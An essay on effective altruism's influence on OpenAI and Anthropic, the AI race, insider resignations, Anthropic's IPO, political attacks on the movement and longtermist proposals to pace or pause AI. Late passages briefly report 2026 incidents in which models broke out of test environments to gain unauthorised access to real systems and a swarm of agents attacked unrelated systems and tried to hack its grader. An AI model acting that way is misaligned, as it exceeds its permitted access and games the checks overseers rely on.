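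Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were unusually close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who was then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy said that it would judge the partnership partly on whether the partnership changed OpenAI's behavior. There is little public evidence either way. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky and reviewed correspondence from the time could say only that he had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter was all but certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, but thought it would probably have looked for investors and set up its for-profit arm sooner. If so, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's move into business.

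Another commenter in the thread thought the money might have mattered more. The commenter compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs perhaps $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. At that rate, $30 million buys thirty draws and a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. But the commenter conceded that $30 million would add little if OpenAI had access to much more money, and its original backers had promised up to $1 billion.

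### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

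Much of Anthropic's early money came from similar circles. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round, of $124 million, led by Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led a further round of $580 million. FTX collapsed later that year, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for defrauding its customers.

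Tallinn told Semafor that he had had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He said it was "great to have this safety-focused thing", but it was also "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. By April 2023 he thought his plan to steer AI by investing had failed. He said Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other AI company he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic hadn't signed it. Anthropic's Jack Clark said that the company doesn't sign petitions.

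In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei explains why he chose to work on AI despite its risks. He started out as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to do that. He soon came to think that AI would also bring serious risks, and he wondered whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the risk depended heavily on how people built and governed AI, so a company that built it well could make the world safer than it would be without that company.

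Amodei calls Anthropic's plan for influencing other AI companies a "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them. Its reputation for responsible behaviour also attracts researchers, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

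Amodei admits that although Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, leading also speeds up the field. He still thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are enormous and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

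### Joining with doubts

Carlsmith had studied the dangers of AI at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years when he left for Anthropic in November 2025. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. He explains the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. Frontier companies are well placed to study alarming behaviour in real models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He judges that this work outweighs the harm of its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that Anthropic's staff would then be doing something else, possibly something useful.

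His own choice doesn't depend on whether Anthropic does good overall. He knows people whose safety work seems valuable even though they do it at organisations he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to do harm overall. Someone who works at a harmful organisation should expect to strengthen it somewhat, but the good they do might outweigh that.

Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will help cause the disaster. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that even the best available plan is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in a hurry.

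He also rejects one of Amodei's reasons, arguing that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't justify the present risk. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because those people would also be better off waiting at least a few years. In his view, the only viable justification for building it now is that somebody else otherwise will. He would prefer a global agreement not to build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

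The argument that somebody else will build advanced AI anyway sounds like the reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody wants to hold back alone. Perhaps each company should therefore act as it would want all of them to act. Carlsmith replies that some competitors apparently intend to keep going whatever others do, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a common policy. That is a fair answer to the case for withdrawing alone, but it doesn't excuse a company from supporting rules that would bind everyone, which Carlsmith says Anthropic should be ready to do.

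He thinks that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. It is hard to say in advance when that would be. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic too but was speaking for himself, said in an interview quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what the AI wanted, he would ask what stopping would achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. This reasoning gives a company grounds to continue when the evidence is unclear, which seems the most likely situation.

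One reader called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that somehow reached the opposite conclusion. The criticism is unfair, since someone can consistently think that nobody should be racing to build advanced AI and that the people already doing so need better advice. But his position relies heavily on the good that insiders do, and he says he is wary of plans that require crippling commercial sacrifices from Anthropic.

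### Leaving in alarm

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't claim it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies shouldn't make that decision on their own.

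He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore better evidence of what one insider expected than of anything Anthropic had done, especially as he had worked there for only four months. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its products, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

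The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith all think that AI could kill everyone and that current safety work is inadequate. Carlsmith also shares Coxon's view that no private company should be allowed to impose that risk. They disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good by staying at Anthropic. Coxon also questioned the premise that keeps people there, telling Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If rivals are less close or less reckless than Anthropic's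 staff believe, a careful company gains less by racing them.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic makes the world safer. Suppose Anthropic has a 70 per cent chance of leading, and the risk of everyone being killed is 10 per cent if it leads and 20 per cent if a rival does. Anthropic then accounts for seven percentage points of the total risk and its rivals together for six. But the total, 13 per cent, is lower than the 20 per cent in a world without Anthropic. Adler's remark is more worrying if Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, or if its lead makes them less careful.

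### A movement with shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction.

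Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has to balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Its directors still have a lot of freedom to decide how much each counts.

Much of the new wealth may go to charity. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* traces this interest in charity to a car journey that Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, took as doctoral students, when they discussed which charities do the most good. The company has also promised 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the flotation price, to a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that about half of the company's employees take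 part in a scheme that matches their donations, three to one for early staff.

Donations on this scale give effective altruists another reason to work at Anthropic, besides safety. They also create a conflict of interest. One commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that someone whose judgement might show that a model is unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict is real, but decided to accept shares for now, partly to donate more and partly for personal reasons such as security and supporting a family. Another Anthropic employee, who has legally committed half of their shares to charity, thought friendships and status at work were a much stronger source of bias than money.

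Pledging to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose delaying a dangerous model would cut Anthropic's value by a tenth from its flotation price. The public benefit fund would lose $7.5 billion, enough to avert about 1.8 million deaths if the fund could spend it all on mosquito nets at the cost GiveWell estimated for the Congolese grant. Nobody could spend that much on nets at that price, and the fund may well have other priorities. But an altruist who expects to do a great deal of good with the proceeds has a moral reason, as well as a selfish one, to protect the share price.

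*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Connor Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The career moves and funding described above give some support to his first criticism. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both went from the largest EA-linked funder to Anthropic, and charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to campaign against the company.

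But these ties don't always stop people from speaking out. Tallinn owned shares in Anthropic when the institute he co-founded called for a pause. His influence seems to have shrunk as the company has grown. In 2026 he told the physicist Stephen Hsu that each shareholder now has less and less of a voice. The charge that effective altruists want to hand the future over to AI is weaker, since many of them joined the field to stop AI from taking over.

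### Did the strategy lower the risk?

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. Much of what Anthropic's defenders cite is costly restraint. In an exchange described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said that in the past year Anthropic had, at commercial cost, supported California's AI safety law (SB 53), put strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models, refused to sell to companies based in China and delayed Mythos, a particularly powerful model. Tallinn called the Mythos delay the first serious exception to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on others.

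Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its in-house chip team and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also cited a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had once committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer committed it to do so alone. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and said the company needed the flexibility, but agreed that it could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better.

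Neither list settles much. Giving up revenue is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of catastrophe. I think the change to the scaling policy is the most important item on either list. A careful company is safer than its rivals partly because it would stop when they wouldn't, and Anthropic weakened its public promise to stop. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the independent group SaferAI had already cut its score for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after an earlier revision of the policy replaced numerical limits with vaguer ones. SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. These scores measure how a company manages risk, which is only loosely related to how much danger its models pose.

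Accidents also cast some doubt on how much safer Anthropic's caution makes it than OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This suggests that Anthropic's precautions were not good enough to prevent a kind of failure that its main rival also suffered, though one such announcement from each company is too little evidence to conclude that they are equally dangerous.

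There is less evidence about the effect on rivals. Amodei's story about recruits is plausible, but he has more reason than anyone to believe it. He also notes that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and that the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This is consistent with a race to the top, although governments may have had their own reasons for wanting outside scrutiny.

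People worried about safety have helped to advance the technology. Amodei was a key figure at OpenAI in developing the language models that led to ChatGPT, and Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in making AI more capable. Anthropic was cautious at first. Tallinn said it could have released Claude much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns, and some early investors apparently got the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. Amodei now says that its strategy works far better when it is at the frontier. OpenAI and Google would have competed without Anthropic, so nobody knows how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the company.

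Industry-wide spending doesn't suggest that safety has become a priority either. Tallinn told Hsu that the world now spends roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and almost certainly less than $1 billion on safety research. Both figures are rough guesses, and he warned that the second depends on what one counts as safety research.

Building frontier AI is also supposed to make a developer's warnings more credible. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, and in November it delayed training its next model. But Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. Coxon's resignation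 was harder to dismiss as advertising, and his three years of helping to build the technology gave his words weight. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, on the grounds that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger.

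## How much of the AI race do these beliefs explain?

Worry about AI helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, but companies whose founders never shared it are racing too. People disagree about whether the beliefs produced the race or merely excused it. In March 2023 a commenter on a forum post by Akash wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race", arguing that the front-runners were all safety companies and that ChatGPT had attracted billions of dollars from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) claims instead that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified an oligarchy they already wanted to build. If so, they would have built much the same oligarchy without it.

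### Following the money

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported that month in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

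Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a hundred-thousandth of what the five companies have committed. The two Anthropic funding rounds that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led came to $704 million, though other investors contributed and all of them got shares in return. Together, the grant and the two rounds equal about one part in 4,000 of the companies' commitments. Effective altruists have also paid for safety research and campaigning, but even if they had spent $10 billion on AI in all, the companies' commitments would be 300 times as large.

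These totals are weak evidence of who started the race, because early money can matter more than later money. Musk, OpenAI's best-known backer, put his contribution at $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, and Open Philanthropy gave nearly as much. In 2017 a sum that size could still make a difference to a leading AI laboratory.

### What did the founders want?

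If someone builds AI for the money, we would expect them to put up with a non-profit only until it gets in the way. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, made some private evidence on this public. In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the notes in her order sending the case to trial (Fortune 2026). In May, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). That is about a thousand times Open Philanthropy's grant.

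Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, remembers Brockman similarly. Hedley suggested that AI laboratories could avoid an arms race by forming a coalition that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. He told the New Yorker that Brockman kept coming back to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" (quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026).

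Both pieces of evidence come from Brockman's opponents. Musk's lawyers chose the lines from the notes, and the jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The notes also show that Brockman wanted more than money. He feared that Musk's terms would "nuke" his side's "ability to choose" as well as "the economics".

People who want power over AI can be expected to object to others controlling it, but not to controlling it themselves. Musk fits this fairly well. In 2015 he and Altman agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies of Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg, according to trial evidence described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two years later, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed a share structure, which OpenAI never adopted, that would have given Musk a bare majority and the two of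 them 11 per cent each, Local News Matters reports. Musk told the court that AI could end up "killing us all" if people seeking profit got hold of it. He later acknowledged that his AI company, xAI, is for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

But sincere fear would produce much of the same behaviour. Anyone who believes the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future has a reason to want control of it and to distrust everyone else's motives.

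The founders' writing from before they had an AI company to promote is more revealing. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, he told Musk in an email later made public through their legal dispute that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

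Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "speciesist". By his account, Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, as long as AI survived (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk had a case to win, but Axios calls the story "oft-told", so he didn't invent it for the trial.

Neither man's reasoning depends on longtermism. They needed only to think that AI was dangerous and that somebody worse would build it if they didn't.

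Curiosity could keep scientists working on AI even if they thought it dangerous and expected no great reward. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Hinton admits that he carried on because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. By contrast, Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, isn't worried about extinction and runs a $3 billion AI company.

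Bostrom's calculations for people alive today suggest that those who hope for cures within their own lifetimes should be impatient. Amodei went into AI partly because he hoped to treat diseases that had affected his family, but he now argues for slower progress, so this hope can't be his only motive. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has long described the company's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Curiosity and the hope of cures would explain that aim about equally well.

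Meta's AI work didn't begin with a fear of extinction. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* promises everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. Meta is still one of the five companies behind the $3 trillion, which suggests that commercial motives are enough to keep a company in the race.

National competition seems to have come later. Altman and Musk were worrying about Google in 2015, and would presumably have been worrying about China if national competition had started the race. The forum commenter reported that a Peking University professor, Zhu Song-Chun, told a political conference in China in early 2023, after ChatGPT had shown what was possible, that the country must go all in to beat the United States to AGI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that the Trump administration now argues that the safety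 views associated with effective altruism could make America fall behind China. So national rivalry is a large part of why the race is hard to stop, though it does little to explain why it began.

### Who admits to being an effective altruist?

The leaders of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to effective altruism, reject the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document that guides Claude's behaviour, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also insists that he isn't a member (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Altman has been harsher, calling effective altruism an incredibly flawed movement, according to The Wall Street Journal in November 2023. Nobody has shown that Musk joined, but he praised MacAskill's book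 on longtermism.

I don't read much into the denials, because Bankman-Fried's fraud made the label embarrassing and people can accept most of the movement's reasoning without joining it. The executives' earlier actions are better evidence. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with dangerous AI. Alexander links to the 62-page record. Amodei, at least, didn't take up these worries to justify a company he already had.

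### Are the warnings advertising?

Many critics think that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. Richard Seymour makes this case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), calling the warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Seymour's account, the warnings imply that a machine powerful enough to destroy us all must be worth a huge share of society's resources. They also make the danger a reason for conscientious people to build the machine before the wicked do.

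Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say but thinks they are confused. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers notice a regularity in the model's behaviour, call it a goal, and then imagine that this goal could cause the model to form others, such as preserving itself.

This is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because an AI system that reliably gets around restrictions can do harm whether or not it has real goals. Seymour's point about money is stronger, because it could be true even if no one is lying.

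Others make the charge differently. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* complains that companies like Anthropic regularly warn of danger and then raise tens of billions of dollars. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth. On the right, the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

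In October 2026 Alexander replied to three versions of the charge, which are that the warnings are hype, a distraction from present harms, or a ploy to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. He offers three kinds of evidence that the companies didn't make up the danger:

- **Independent researchers are worried too.** In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.
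- **People have given up money to warn about it.** Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.
- **The warnings are older than the companies.** Besides the 2013 discussion, Alexander cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations would cooperate.

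Alexander overstates one point when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since he has just explained that Hinton quit Google to speak out. But the evidence as a whole is more than enough to refute Sacks's idea of a staged panic. It is much weaker against Seymour's argument, because a sincere warning can still make a product sound impressive.

Talk of extinction may not be good advertising, since the industry's biggest sellers aren't copying it. Curi and Caputo report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to build a more positive message about AI because the public is turning against it. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 set a record, CBS News reported, but one company's example isn't enough to tell whether its warnings helped or hurt.

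The suspicion about regulation also has some basis. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft law that would let the US government block a model posing a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls it "a bad joke". Thresholds that high would do little to keep small competitors out of the market, so the draft is weak evidence of a plan to monopolise it. It fits better with the simpler complaint that companies prefer rules they can accept.

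### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

US officials have used the movement's name as an insult for people who want to restrain AI. An early case arose from a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026)). In a post on 27 February 2026, reproduced in the forum thread *Department of War*, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and called its terms of service "defective altruism".

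Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Neither of Anthropic's conditions has much to do with effective altruism, since a civil-liberties group with no interest in the far future could have demanded both.

The attacks spread in September, after Coxon resigned and several AI leaders called for slower development. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" (Scribner). Gold (2026) also reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the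 administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

In a memo that circulated in the White House that month, a Trump political adviser complained that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists are concerned about animals that might be able to suffer, including shrimp. The adviser also claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

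Forlini (2026) suggests in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the attacks on effective altruism are meant to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into law. Officials also fear that a slowdown could bring down the stock market. But most people who worry about AI are not effective altruists. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all called for slower development by then, and in a Politico poll 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

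The movement's critics include a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, as well as Trump's allies. The donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Defenders point to the movement's older work. Jamil (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, cites the $1.4 billion that donors have directed to charities through evaluators such as GiveWell, money expected to save over 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists care only about hypothetical people, but it doesn't address what they have done in AI.

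### What would have happened anyway?

Most of the $3 trillion would probably have gone into AI even if effective altruism had never existed. All five companies were founded before the movement got its name, and the prospect of profit and the fear of falling behind are enough to explain their spending. DeepMind would very likely have existed too, since Tallinn's stake was so small.

The role of these beliefs in OpenAI's founding is harder to judge. Without Altman's and Musk's fears about Google, OpenAI might not have started in 2015, and it would have had less reason to start as a non-profit. But those fears didn't come from effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy made its grant more than a year after the launch.

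Effective altruism made the most difference at Anthropic, where it influenced who joined, who invested early and probably how cautious the company was. But the founders already worked at OpenAI, and without Anthropic many of them would presumably have kept building models there or at a competitor.

The beliefs may also have affected when the race took off. If fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI, it also helped to produce ChatGPT, which prompted other companies to spend far more. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT's language model, in 2017, so somebody would probably have released a similar product before long. The commenter's claim that the safety community created the race is therefore too strong, but members of that community may well have helped to start it sooner.

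## What is the longtermist case for slowing down, and how strong is it?

Some of the people whose fears may have brought the AI race forward now want to slow it down. Longtermists among them rely on three claims:

- Extinction is final.
- Delay costs very little compared with the length of the future. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, one percentage point of safety can be worth a delay of 10 million years.
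- People can use the extra time to make AI safer.

A government that delays superintelligence and later decides it was too careful can still build it, but launching too soon could cause extinction, which is irreversible. It therefore makes sense to err on the side of caution. This argument fails if the delay also becomes permanent.

Delay has a downside even for longtermists. At Carlsmith's background risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, each year of waiting has to make AI about 0.1 percentage points safer to be worthwhile. That is a small improvement, but a delay in which nobody learns anything wouldn't achieve it.

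### What could the time buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two and they spent it on alignment.

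Researchers have more to study now. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them, a kind of failure nobody could examine in 2023. But the incident also suggests that years of alignment research had not kept up with the models. Nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk another year would remove, and Gan's model of a 12-month pause relies on an assumption about how fast researchers learn.

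Slowing down would also allow time for work that depends less on what researchers learn from models. Companies could secure their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) so that a less careful rival can't steal them. Outside evaluators could get to know a company's systems before a crisis. Legislators need time too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI could hardly program at all four years ago and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

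This comparison weakens Amodei's own objection to a pause in 2023. If law and diplomacy are that slow, a six-month pause then could have been useful even if there was little to learn from the models. Perhaps governments would have wasted the time, since they rarely prepare for dangers they can't yet see. But that is a different objection, and it could also apply to a pause now.

### From a six-month pause to a global ban

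Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is about the order in which technologies arrive, more than their overall speed. Suppose an engineered virus is five years away and the vaccine against it is ten. Delaying all of science by three years still leaves people unprotected for five years, while delaying only the virus cuts the gap to two. Similarly, slowing AI helps most if safety research carries on at full speed.

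In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an influential argument that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She argued that societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning, and that no country gains by winning a race to build something that kills its own citizens. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company agreed.

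By 2025 campaigners were asking for much more. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban. According to Bostrom, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. That October, another Future of Life Institute statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

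In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Pacing means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause, which he thinks would leave the world in a worse position when progress resumed. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

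*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes ways the government could slow AI development. It could make companies use all their computing power to run existing models, which would amount to a temporary pause. Or it could require them to use at least 70 per cent for serving customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving no more than 5 per cent for anything else. A company might pass off work on stronger models as safety research. To discourage this, auditors would make it publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, since few companies would want to give their rivals a breakthrough.

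In his September essay, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In November he added principles for legislation. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that one of these principles is to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

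The AI Futures Project would go further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

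| Proposal | What people would hold back | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Dangerous technologies, but not protective ones | Protective technologies catch up |
| Grace, 2022 | AI progress, by a range of means | No single condition |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and research on algorithms | No fixed condition |
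| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI research and development | High confidence in a safe method, or China refuses a deal |
| Amodei, 2026 | Models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Safety and security catch up |

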